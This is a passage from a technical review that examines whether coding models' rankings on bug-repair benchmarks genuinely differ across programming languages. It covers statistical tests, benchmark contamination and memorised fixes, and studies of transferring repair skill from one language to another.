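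The right test compares the two gaps, which differ by 13 points here. Each gap has a standard error of 5.8 points, so the standard error of their difference is √(5.8² + 5.8²) = 8.2 points. The 13-point difference is 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

A significant difference between the gaps establishes an interaction, but model A might still be ahead in both languages. Establishing a flip requires model A to be significantly ahead in one language and significantly behind in the other.

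GLM-4.7's lead over Opus 4.5 in Go falls well short of this standard. GLM-4.7 succeeded in 31 of 180 attempts and Opus 4.5 in 27 of 180, a difference of 2.2 points. The standard errors of the two scores are 4.4 and 3.9 points. The standard error of the lead depends on how strongly the models' results correlate across tasks. It is about 4.2 points at a correlation of 0.5. Even at a correlation of 0.9, it would be 1.9 points, and the lead would still not be significant.

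In Python, Opus 4.5 leads by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 5.9 if the correlation is 0.5. The gap therefore changes by 11.1 points between the languages, which is 1.5 times its standard error of 7.2. With a correlation of 0.7, the change would be borderline significant, but only if someone had chosen these two models and two languages before seeing the scores.

### Which reported flips survive

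The seven models in *SWE-rebench V2* form 21 pairs and its five languages form 10, which makes 210 possible tests for an interaction, none of them chosen in advance. About ten of these would be significant at the 5% level even if no interaction existed. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/210, the next smallest to be below 0.05/209, and so on until one fails.

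The number of reversals in this set is no higher than chance would produce. Among pairs of models less than 10 points apart overall, the model with the lower overall score is ahead in 9 of 90 single-language comparisons. If each overall gap applied equally in all five languages, sampling noise alone would produce around 16 reversals at a task-by-task correlation of 0.5 and around 8 at 0.9.

When each model attempts each task only once, a simpler check is the size of the lead. A lead of fewer than six tasks can't be significant at the 5% level in McNemar's test, even if the leader solves every task the other model solves, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. For six tosses, the figure is 3.1%. In Zheng and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Multilingual, every lead is smaller than six tasks, so none of the changes of leader is significant.

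Some of the larger swings are harder to attribute to chance. The table gives the estimated size of each in standard errors, using 20% disagreement for the two Sol models and Wang's rule where nothing better is available.

| Models | Languages | Change in the gap (points) | Estimated error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 | Python and Go | 11 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol and GPT 5.6 Sol | Clojure and Dart | 42 | 17 | 2.4 |
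| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and distilled R1 | Java and PHP | 10 | 3.0 to 4.1 | 2.5 to 3.4 |
| o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in MagentLess | Python and Java | 21 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

The two Sol models differ most in Clojure and Dart, which have 13 and 14 tasks, but this is the most extreme of 78 possible pairs of languages. After correcting for 78 tests, a difference must be at least about 3.4 standard errors to be significant, and this one is smaller.

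Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the distilled R1 come closer. The lower error in the table assumes that half the variance comes from differences between attempts, which the 15 patches per bug in Campos and colleagues' experiment would mostly average out. But the top seven models and four languages allow 126 tests, which raises the threshold to about 3.5. The Wilcoxon tests in the revised paper compare each model with the best one in the same language, so they don't test whether the difference between two models changes from one language to another. Nobody has published a test of that change.

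Only the MagentLess result passes a strict correction, and barely. A result must be about 4.1 standard errors from zero to pass after correcting for all 1,008 combinations of two models and two languages in that harness. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that no Java task was resolved by both models. DeepSeek-R1's advantage in Java is therefore very unlikely to be luck. o3-mini's lead in Python is less certain, at about 1.9 standard errors, so the evidence for an interaction is stronger than the evidence for a flip. The Java advantage also disappeared in the other two harnesses, and a small p-value cannot establish whether the language, the projects or the harness caused it.

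Scala remains only a promising candidate. Opus 5.5's lead over GPT 6.1 Sol is 17 points larger in Scala than overall, which is about 1.6 standard errors on 18 tasks. In the earlier set, Opus 4.5's lead over GLM-4.7 is about 5 points, or one standard error, larger in Scala than in the other four languages. Two results in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but the prediction would have to be tested on new Scala tasks.

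Gemini 2.0 Flash leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Python by about 5 points on 82 bugs, or roughly 1.5 standard errors by Wang's rule. Campos and colleagues also observed tidier indentation across Gemini's 1,230 Python patches, which is a known cause of the lead and matters only in Python. The interaction between model and language is therefore probably real, even if it has more to do with formatting than with finding bugs.

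### Indistinguishable neighbours, clear interactions

Liu and colleagues (September 2026) show that chance can obscure a ranking even with 500 tasks. They analysed the task-by-task results that the SWE-bench maintainers publish, with submissions from 2023 to 2025. The top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified form 29 adjacent pairs, and McNemar's test found no significant difference within any pair. The smallest p-value was 0.545, and the typical gap within a pair was one task.

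The top ten entries all resolved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, which leaves 164 to distinguish them. Deleting the other 336 would spread out the percentages but wouldn't change the test result, because the test already excludes tasks with identical outcomes. With the current pattern of disagreement, it would take about 26,000 tasks to separate a typical pair of neighbours near the top.

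The same test can separate models whose scores are further apart. On the full SWE-bench test set, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 adjacent pairs. Even among the top thirty models on Verified, 194 of the 435 possible pairs differed significantly before correction and 41 after Holm's correction. When the test doesn't separate two neighbouring models, their order is uncertain, but they aren't necessarily equal.

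Yet on the same 500 tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the effect of the harness clearly depended on the model. They compared the gap between two harnesses under one model with the gap under another, resampling the tasks 100,000 times to estimate the error. Six of nine comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction. In one case, the better of two harnesses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the worse one with GPT-4o, and the gap changed by 15 points. 500 tasks are enough to detect a change of that size, but not a one-task gap between neighbours in the ranking.

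This is good evidence that interactions exist in issue resolution, but it all comes from Python, so it doesn't show that they exist between languages. The data are also observational, since teams chose and tuned their own combinations. Each submission is a single run, and when a team resubmitted the same model and harness later, the scores typically differed by 27 tasks, and in one case by 116. The tests don't account for that source of error.

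### What more tasks cannot fix

More tasks reduce sampling error, but they don't make a ranking valid for harnesses or languages that the benchmark leaves out. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, published in October, measured this limit for harnesses. For one benchmark, they define the reliability of a model ranking as

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

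M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than on others, H is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others, and R is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. As t grows, the terms with T and R shrink toward zero, but H/h stays the same.

In nine agent benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of the benchmarks had two or three harnesses, so the individual estimates are imprecise, but the limit on what more tasks can add follows from the formula.

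Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. This is compatible with SWE-bench Verified failing to separate neighbours, because a ranking can be highly reliable across a wide range of ability even when the order of its closest entries is nearly arbitrary. Liu and colleagues found the same contrast with a related measure, which was 0.994 across all 134 entries but 0.475 among the top ten.

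Hardy and colleagues did not include programming language in their analysis, but the reasoning applies to it too. Someone who wants a ranking that holds across languages needs to test more languages, because a thousand extra Python tasks would not change the model-by-language variance. If they only want to rank models on Go, they need more Go projects.

A scoring rule can also reorder agents without any sampling. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues rescored eight submissions to SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for making code faster. The benchmark divides each patch's speedup by that of the developers' patch and averages these ratios with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to very low values. To limit this effect, it raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, but a task at that floor still counts a thousand times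 as much in the calculation as one on which the agent matches the developers.

Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5 without changing the patches. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs swapped order. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third even though its score rose, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gained more from the milder penalty. Pass-or-fail repair benchmarks don't have this problem, since every task counts equally. But no significance test on the tasks would reveal a flip caused by using different scoring rules in two languages.

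### What would show a real interaction

Even if models have real strengths in particular languages, these benchmarks are too small to detect them reliably. Suppose that model A is truly 5 points better than model B in Python and 5 points worse in Go. With 60 tasks per language and the models disagreeing on 20% of them, a test for the interaction would detect this difference only about 23% of the time, so most real flips of that size would look like noise. The data therefore justify doubt about particular flips, but they do not show that models have the same relative strengths in every language.

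For a given pair of models, an experiment with about 310 tasks per language would have 80% power to detect that 10-point interaction. Showing that the ranking flips takes more tasks, because each 5-point gap has to be significant on its own. That requires roughly 630 tasks per language for 80% power on each gap. The tasks should come from many projects. If each project supplied ten tasks, and the difference between the models had a correlation of 0.1 within projects, the variance would be 1.9 times as large and the experiment would need about 1,200 tasks per language.

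Every model should attempt every task several times in at least two harnesses, under the same scoring rule. Before running the test, researchers should name the models and languages they expect to differ. Afterwards, they should correct for the number of comparisons and publish the result on each task. Parallel tasks would rule out the task mix as a cause. They might also reduce the error, because a task that favours one model in Python would probably favour it in Go too. A second set of tasks, from other projects, could then show whether the flip also appears outside the first set.

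Enough tasks already exist for some languages. The full *SWE-rebench V2* collection has 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories, including about 6,900 in Python and 6,600 in Go. But the tasks were released for training models, so a model that does unusually well on the Go tasks may have been trained on them.

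## Training data and memorised bugs as causes of language-specific strength

Three parts of training could cause a real rank flip by making one model better at a particular language: the share of each language in the pretraining code, the languages of the tasks used in later training, and known bugs whose fixes were in the training data. Each can change the ranking only if it differs between models.

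Leading laboratories rarely publish the language mix of their training data, so outsiders can't check whether the top-ranked model in a language was trained on more of it. Most explanations of a particular change in ranking are therefore inferences, often from older models whose data is public.

### Language shares in pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents and code. The pretraining data of StarCoder, an open model from 2023, is among the best documented. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had 20 million Java files, 14 million C and C++ files and 12 million Python files, out of 305 million. The Stack v2, a larger public collection with data up to September 2023, is more evenly split between Java and Python, with 8.0 million Java repositories and 7.5 million Python ones according to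 *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026).

StarCoder's repair results don't follow these shares. On the matched programming contest bugs, it did slightly better in Python than in Java, although its training data had two thirds more Java files than Python files. However, its developers finished by training it further on Python alone, which may have made up for the smaller number of Python files.

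Laboratories that collect code from the same public websites will end up with similar mixes of languages, so these mixes should mainly make all their models better in some languages than in others. To change the ranking of models, a laboratory would have to depart from the usual mix, for example by buying private code in one language. Its model should then do better in that language on any benchmark and in any harness.

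The distilled R1 and Llama 3.3 had nearly the same pretraining, so pretraining is unlikely to explain the distilled R1's large PHP lead in the tests by Campos and colleagues.

### Practice tasks in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, laboratories improve coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software runs the tests, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. These tasks require projects that still build and run, which are scarce, so the mix of tasks depends on which projects a laboratory can get running. This mix probably differs more between laboratories than the pretraining mix does.

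Public collections of training tasks vary widely in their mix of programming languages. SWE-smith offered 50,000 tasks in 2025, all from Python projects, while about 22% of the tasks in SWE-rebench V2 are in Python and 21% in Go. A model trained mainly on SWE-smith would improve most in Python, unless the skill carried over fully to other languages.

An advantage of this kind should last from one model version to the next and appear on new tasks. It might also be largest in the harness used for training. The Claude models' lead in Scala fits this pattern because it appeared in two generations of Opus. Claude Opus 5 also did better on Python in Claude Code than in OpenCode, which fits too. But both results come from few tasks, and Anthropic has not published which languages its practice tasks use.

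### Estimates of leaked bugs

Contamination means that test tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. Unlike the other two causes, it should give a model an advantage only on those particular bugs, so any resulting lead should shrink or vanish on new bugs in the same language.

Estimates of contamination depend heavily on what researchers count. Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's data for near-copies of benchmark entries and checked the matches by hand. They found 2 of 483 bugs from Defects4J (Java) and 55 of 501 from BugsInPy (Python). *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) checked which benchmark projects were in The Stack, the source of StarCoder's data. Wu and colleagues looked for the code of each fix in The Stack v2.

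| Share found, in per cent | Defects4J (Java) | BugsInPy (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of entries in StarCoder's data | 0.41 | 11.0 |
| Projects in the first version of The Stack | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| Fixes in The Stack v2 | 71.8 | 67.0 |

Python looks much more contaminated in the first row, but not in the third. A search for near-copies can miss a fixed function inside a much longer file, which may be why it found so few Defects4J bugs. But a model may not memorise a fix that appears only once among millions of training files.

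Campos and colleagues cite the leakage figures of 0.41% and 11.0%, but note that BugsInPy was still the hardest set for their models, which scored lowest in Python when they were given only the faulty function. This suggests that leakage did not raise Python scores very much, but the evidence is weak because the leakage figures are for StarCoder, which was not among the 13 models, and because indentation errors also lowered the Python scores.

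Memorised bugs could also affect the ranking of models even when average scores are low. If 11% of the 82 Python bugs had leaked, that would be nine bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led by the equivalent of fewer than three. A model that had memorised a few more of those nine than the other models could therefore have come first.

Models differ in how much they have memorised. Ramos and colleagues measured the average negative log-probability that each model assigned to the tokens in fixed files, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. For the older model CodeGen-Multi, this average was 3.8 times lower on Defects4J files than on files from GitBug-Java, a newer set of Java bugs. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it was only 1.27 times lower. CodeGen-Multi also completed one Defects4J fix word for word, including the comments. Old bugs could therefore help one model much more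 than another.

### The same Java bugs, rewritten

Rewriting a benchmark is one way to test for memorisation, because a remembered fix no longer matches the code. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, rewrote 438 single-function bugs from Defects4J to make a set called Defects4J-Trans. They renamed variables, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, turned `switch` statements into `if` statements, doubled negations and added code that never runs. The faults stayed the same. In this invented example, the loop reads one element too many both before and after the rewriting:

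```java
// Original
for (int i = 0; i <= values.length; i++) {
    sum += values[i];
}

// Rewritten
int index = 0;
while (index <= numbers.length) {
    if (false) { total = 0; }
    total += numbers[index];
    index++;
}
```

Li and colleagues gave 11 open models 200 attempts at each bug and inspected the plausible patches by hand. On average, the number of bugs with a correct patch fell by 49.48%, from 78 to 40 per model, and the number with a plausible patch fell by 42.90%, from 124 to 71. The table shows correct repairs and each model's rank.

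| | Original | Rank | Rewritten | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechless-CodeLlama 34B | 107 | 1 | 66 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 94 | 2 | 45 | 2 |
| StarChat2 15B | 92 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter 33B | 87 | 4 | 37 | 6= |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 77 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Artigenz-Coder 6.7B | 75 | 6 | 43 | 3 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 74 | 7 | 37 | 6= |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | 71 | 8 | 42 | 4 |
| WaveCoder 6.7B | 65 | 9 | 34 | 9 |
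| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 63 | 10 | 36 | 8 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter 6.7B | 56 | 11 | 27 | 11 |

The order changed, but the top two models and the last one kept their places. Spearman's rank correlation between the two columns is 0.62 for correct patches and 0.57 for plausible patches. Of the 55 pairs of models, 14 swapped order, and half of those pairs included StarChat2. Without StarChat2, the correlation for correct patches rises to 0.83.

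StarChat2 is a version of StarCoder2, which was trained on The Stack v2. Wu and colleagues found most of the Defects4J fixes in that dataset, so StarChat2's fall from third to tenth is what we would expect if it had memorised them. But other models had probably seen many of the same fixes, and none of those models fell nearly as far.

### Memory or sensitivity to unfamiliar code

The rewriting also made the code stranger, since programmers rarely negate a condition twice or write a block that can never run. A model could fail for that reason even if it had memorised nothing. Li and colleagues noticed that many patches changed the added code instead of the real fault.

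Distraction may explain part of the drop. When Li and colleagues marked the faulty lines for four of the models, those models' average rose from 32 correct repairs to 49. They had averaged 75 on the original code without marks. Marking the lines would probably have raised that score too, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from distraction and how much from lost memory.

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, used only changes that human reviewers had rated as natural, such as renaming a variable or swapping the two sides of a comparison. The drops in success rates on Defects4J were much smaller, at 4 to 16 percentage points across seven models, and the order of the models stayed the same.

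Even these drops are probably overestimates, because De Koning and colleagues included only bugs that a model had solved at least once in their original form. Some of those successes, especially by weak models, were lucky and would not have recurred even on unchanged code.

Some evidence supports memorisation as a cause. The open models tended to lose more performance on the files they had predicted best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o lost none on average on GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023, although they had solved only 37 and 17 of these bugs respectively. Some evidence also supports sensitivity, because the losses of three of the four open models rose again on the code they had predicted worst. Both causes probably contribute.

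Neither training data nor memorised bugs explains much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advantage over GPT-4o in Java. On the original code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes the equivalent of 316 repairs and GPT-4o 230, calculated by multiplying each success rate by the number of bugs it covers. On the rewritten code, the figures are 296 and 216, so the lead shrinks only from 86 to 80.

Rewritten benchmarks eventually leak into training data too. *CausalRepair* (2026) still used Defects4J-Trans as a precaution against leakage, because the set came out in October 2024, after the training cutoff of the model it tested. The precaution no longer works for newer models whose training data extends past that date.

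### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python issues used in many coding comparisons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions.

To check the tests, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required details missing from the issue. In one task from the pylint project, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails.

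To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the task for at least some issues. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one issue when given only the task's identifier.

Some correct answers in such a test don't come from memorising the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for tasks from outside the benchmark. Reproducing exact wording and comments is stronger evidence of memorisation than naming a file, which a model may be able to guess.

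Memorised fixes and tests that require unstated details make each other worse as problems. If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't mention, a model that remembers the developers' fix can pass while an equally skilled model fails. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

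### How memory could produce a lead in Python only

Suppose that model B is truly 3 points better than model A in both Python and Go. The Python benchmark has 500 tasks, and 80 of them can be passed only by using a detail missing from the issue. Model A has memorised that detail for 40 of the 80, and B for none. This adds 8 points to A's Python score, so A leads by 5 points. If neither model has memorised any of the Go tasks, B still leads by 3 points there. The ranking therefore flips between the two languages, even though B is better in both.

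This requires some models to have memorised more tasks than others, and OpenAI did not publish how many each model remembered. Contamination also affects languages other than Python. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual for signs of memorisation and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. If one company removes such tasks and another doesn't, their published scores on the same benchmark are not comparable.

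*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measures memorisation more directly. The researchers reveal an issue to a model piece by piece, before it sees any of the project's code, and record whether it can name the affected files, explain the repair or reproduce the patch. The experiment covers only SWE-bench Verified, but repeating it in several languages would show whether one model remembers more in Python than other models do.

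### Rankings without the suspect tasks

Wu and colleagues removed the tasks a model had likely seen in training and compared the scores. They counted a task as contaminated if its project appeared to be in the model's training data and the fix was still in the project's code at the data's cutoff date. Meeting these criteria means that the model could have learned the fix, but doesn't prove that it did.

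On SWE-bench Verified, 174 of the 500 tasks remained for most models. The ten leading entries kept their order, apart from ties. But seven of them used Claude 4 models, so this is a limited test of whether memorisation affects the ranking of different companies' models.

All ten scores fell, partly because the remaining tasks were harder. Tasks that would take a developer more than an hour made up 15% of the remaining tasks, compared with 9% of the full set. The leading entry fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. If the remaining tasks had the original mix of difficulty levels, its score would be 77.6%, so most of its drop may be due to difficulty rather than memorisation. Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for those from 2025.

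The order changed more on the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench. With MagentLess, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 22.7% to 15.5% and o1's from 21.1% to 18.3%, which put o1 ahead. But the new order depends on few tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved nine of its 58 remaining tasks, and o1, whose training data ended earlier, solved 13 of its 71.

DeepSeek-R1's large advantage over o3-mini on Java in the same harness is the only interaction between model and language that passed the strict statistical correction. Memorised fixes probably do not explain the whole advantage, because DeepSeek-R1 resolved nine of the 58 remaining tasks, while o3-mini resolved only seven of all 128.

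## Whether repair skill learned in one language carries over to another

Training on repair tasks in one language gives a model a special advantage in that language only if the skill doesn't carry over to others. Researchers have tried to transfer repair skill between languages by training models further, translating the faulty code, and giving agents written rules. Part of the skill carried over in most experiments. Knowing how to look for a fault and what to change seems to carry over more easily than the syntax needed to write the change. Many of the experiments used small or older models on short contest programs, so the gains may differ for current models.

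### The same fault in C++ and Ruby

The two invented loops below should each add up the first `n` numbers in a list, but both go one number too far.

```cpp
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) sum += values[i];
```

```ruby
(0..n).each { |i| sum += values[i] }
```

In both languages, the diagnosis is that the loop should stop before `n`. The C++ fix replaces `<=` with `<`, while the Ruby fix changes `0..n`, which includes `n`, to `0...n`, which excludes it. A model trained to repair only C++ might diagnose the Ruby fault correctly but not have learned the three-dot syntax needed to fix it.

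The symptoms can differ too. If the list has exactly `n` numbers, Ruby stops with an error when it tries to add a missing value. C++ may add whatever lies next in memory and return a wrong total without warning.

Repairing code in a whole project requires more language-specific knowledge, such as libraries, build tools and test commands. Go's build command doesn't work on a JavaScript project, but reproducing a failure before editing the code helps in both languages.

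### Good explanations and failed fixes

In *Investigating the Transferability of Code Repair for Low-Resource Programming Languages*, Wong, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) measured how well models explain a bug separately from how well they fix it. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the experiment shows how much the two abilities can differ. They compared Python, JavaScript and Java with Perl, Go and Swift, which they classed as low-resource languages, meaning that models have little public code to learn from.

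The method was distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output, so it transfers skill between models rather than between languages. The teacher was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the main student was CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters. In one version, the teacher explained each error and the student wrote the new code. In the other, the student trained on about 400 of the teacher's repairs in the same language, each with an explanation and code, then did both steps itself. GPT-4 judged whether each explanation was accurate and detailed enough to fix the program.

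In the low-resource languages, GPT-4 approved 91.1% of the teacher's explanations, but only 10.0% of the student's fixes passed the tests. The table shows how often a good explanation led to a passing fix, calculated from the published shares.

| | Perl, Go and Swift | Python, JavaScript and Java |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher explains: good explanations (%) | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| Teacher explains: good explanations that led to a passing fix (%) | 10.4 | 15.7 |
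| Trained student does both: good explanations (%) | 86.6 | 78.0 |
| Trained student does both: good explanations that led to a passing fix (%) | 17.8 | 18.1 |

The gap between explaining and fixing is almost as large in Python, JavaScript and Java as in the low-resource languages, so most of it isn't due to a lack of training data for a language. Some of it may also reflect lenient judging by GPT-4. Still, a good explanation was less likely to lead to a working fix in the low-resource languages, and training on code in those languages removed almost all of that disadvantage.

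The syntax errors fit this explanation. In the last round of repair, students that received only explanations averaged 30.9 syntax errors in the low-resource languages, while students trained on code averaged 16.9. In the other three languages, the averages were 20.2 and 15.3. The students that received only explanations seem to have known too little Perl, Go and Swift to carry out a sound plan.

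### Which languages help which

Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, tested far more pairs of languages. They trained a separate version of CodeT5, a small model with 220 million parameters, to repair code in each of 20 languages, then tested each version in 38 languages. They created the bugs by inserting, removing or replacing symbols and words in contest programs. Running tests in so many languages was impractical, so they scored each answer with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the answer matches the correct program.

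The average BLEU score for repair was 0.28 without training, 0.75 after training in a different language and 0.98 after training in the same language. BLEU probably exaggerates how well repair skill carries over between languages. A model that returned the faulty program unchanged could score well, because much of the text would already be right. The untrained model's low score suggests that it often failed to return anything close to the original program, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what kind of answer the task requires.

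The results from training on Brainfuck support this suspicion. Brainfuck is a joke language written with only eight punctuation symbols, so it can hardly teach a model much about how COBOL or Lua programs go wrong. Yet training on it gave an average repair score of 0.77 across the low-resource languages, slightly above the 0.75 from training on Java.

Repair skill carried over better between closely related languages. A model trained on JavaScript scored 0.95 in TypeScript, which adds type declarations to JavaScript, and one trained on Python scored 0.95 in Cython, an extension of Python. These scores are close to the average for training in the same language. For COBOL, the best training language was Python, with a score of 0.78.

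The paper's overall rankings of languages are a poor guide to repair because they combine it with three classification tasks: recognising programs that do the same thing, spotting code that won't compile, and labelling the type of algorithm. Training in another language helped on these tasks too: average scores rose from 0.49 to 0.78, from 0.49 to 0.65 and from 0.01 to 0.47, respectively. Across all four tasks, Kotlin was the best language to train on, and Java and Go benefited most from training in other languages. For repair alone, JavaScript was the best training language, and Go had the lowest score of the ten languages that all four tasks covered. Baltaji and colleagues also tested transfer with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, but only for writing new code.

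### From C++ to Ruby and Rust in three stages

A model trained to repair code in one language can carry over that language's syntax as well as the repair skill. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HELO-APR*, trained CodeLlama 7B on 10,000 C++ repairs and then asked it to repair Ruby programs. Its first answer was valid C++ in 31.58% of cases. Even so, the share of Ruby bugs it repaired at the first attempt rose from 2.17% to 5.88%.

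HELO-APR, the team's method, is meant to carry over the repair skill without the C++ syntax. Ruby and Rust have few collections of verified repairs, so the method creates Ruby and Rust examples from C++ repairs. It discards bugs that depend on features the target language lacks, such as pointer arithmetic. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, translates the correct program and then puts the original bug into the translation. Tests check that the translated program works and that the bug causes the same kind of failure as in C++.

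The translation has to keep the original structure of the code around the bug. If a C++ bug is in the limit of a loop, for example, the Ruby version must keep an explicit limit, because a more idiomatic Ruby loop might not have one.

The model then trains in three stages:

1. It learns to repair C++ programs.
2. It sees a C++ bug, its fix and the matching bug in Ruby or Rust, and learns to write the matching fix.
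3. It learns to repair the Ruby or Rust program without any C++ in the prompt.

The table shows the share of contest bugs that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B repaired at the first attempt after different combinations of stages, in per cent.

| Training | Ruby | Rust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.77 | 37.57 | 31.17 |
| C++ only | 27.86 | 42.77 | 35.32 |
| Stage 3 only | 36.53 | 45.09 | 40.81 |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 38.39 | 48.55 | 43.47 |
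| Stages 1 and 3 | 37.46 | 49.71 | 43.59 |
| All three | **41.80** | **55.49** | **48.65** |

The full method gains 17.5 points over no training. Practice in the new language alone accounts for 9.6 points, and the two stages with C++ add 7.8 more. The practice in Ruby and Rust also relies on C++, because its bugs are translated from that language.

The gain from adding the C++ stages is probably too large to be due to chance. The percentages imply test sets of 323 Ruby bugs and 173 Rust bugs. The fully trained model repaired 231 of these 496 bugs, compared with 196 after stage 3 alone. By the rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, the difference is about three standard errors. Leaving out only stage 1 or only stage 2 reduces the number of repairs by 23 or 24, or about two standard errors, so the evidence that both stages are necessary is weaker.

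Better syntax explains only part of the improvement. The share of DeepSeek-Coder's patches with valid syntax rose by 9 points, from 84% to 93%, but the share that passed the tests rose by 17.5 points, so at least 8 points must have come from better repairs among patches with valid syntax. CodeLlama improved mostly in syntax. Its share of patches with valid syntax rose from 50% to 92%, but its success rate rose only from 1.67% to 11.97%.

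Training on poor translations can make a model worse at repair. When the team skipped the tests that check the translated programs and bugs, DeepSeek-Coder repaired just 4.95% of the Ruby bugs and 2.89% of the Rust bugs after all three stages, far fewer than with no training. Keeping the bugs that depend on C++ features lowered the Rust score from 55.49% to 45.66% with all three stages, but by less than a point with stage 3 alone. Mismatched bugs seem to hurt most when the model is learning to connect the two languages.

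Wang and colleagues also tried the method on 1,000 bugs from real Ruby projects. DeepSeek-Coder's patches became more similar to the developers' patches, with BLEU rising from 58 to 74 out of 100. But nobody ran tests on these patches, so the result doesn't show that more of them worked. The experiments covered only models with about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may gain less because they are already better at Ruby and Rust.

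### A language left out of the tuning

GPT-4o, a larger model, did well in a language that was missing from its repair training, but the experiment cannot show how much the training helped. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on 7,448 repairs of security flaws in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python, then tested it on 119 flaws in TypeScript (*On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair*). An answer counted as correct only if it matched the developers' fix exactly.

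GPT-4o repaired 28.57% of the TypeScript flaws, almost the same as its 28.71% in the seven training languages. VulMaster, a smaller model built to fix security flaws, repaired 28.94% in those languages but only 5.88% in TypeScript.

TypeScript was hardly a new language for GPT-4o. The model's pretraining data almost certainly included a lot of it, and the tuning set had more examples from JavaScript, a close relative, than from any other language. Wang and colleagues also didn't report a TypeScript score for GPT-4o without tuning, so its gain from tuning in that language is unknown.

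The prompt probably mattered more than the tuning. It included three repairs of similar code, and in the seven training languages these examples had a much larger effect:

| GPT-4o, exact matches (%) | Without examples | With three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without tuning | 0.33 | 26.89 |
| With tuning | 7.24 | 28.71 |

In Go, the untuned model with examples scored higher than the tuned one, at 41.02% against 37.72%. If the examples for the TypeScript test were also in TypeScript, they may have supplied much of what the tuning lacked. The comparison with VulMaster is still evidence that a large general model repairs code in an unfamiliar language better than a small specialised one.

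The failures suggest that the main difficulty is sometimes finding the fault rather than writing the fix. GPT-4o had changed the wrong part of the code in 49 of the 100 failed Go answers that the team examined, and in 43 of the 100 in C and C++. This was the most common problem in both groups, and knowing the syntax perfectly would not have solved it. GPT-4o lacked the error message and explanation that made the fault much easier to find in the earlier experiment by Wong and colleagues.

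### Repairing a bug in another language

A model can also use its skill in another language without any extra training. LANTERN, a system from Luo, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement*, translates a bug into a different language, repairs it there and translates the result back. It works in a loop:

1. The model tries to repair the program in its original language, and the system runs the tests.
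2. If no patch passes, the system looks up similar bugs and the languages in which earlier repairs succeeded.
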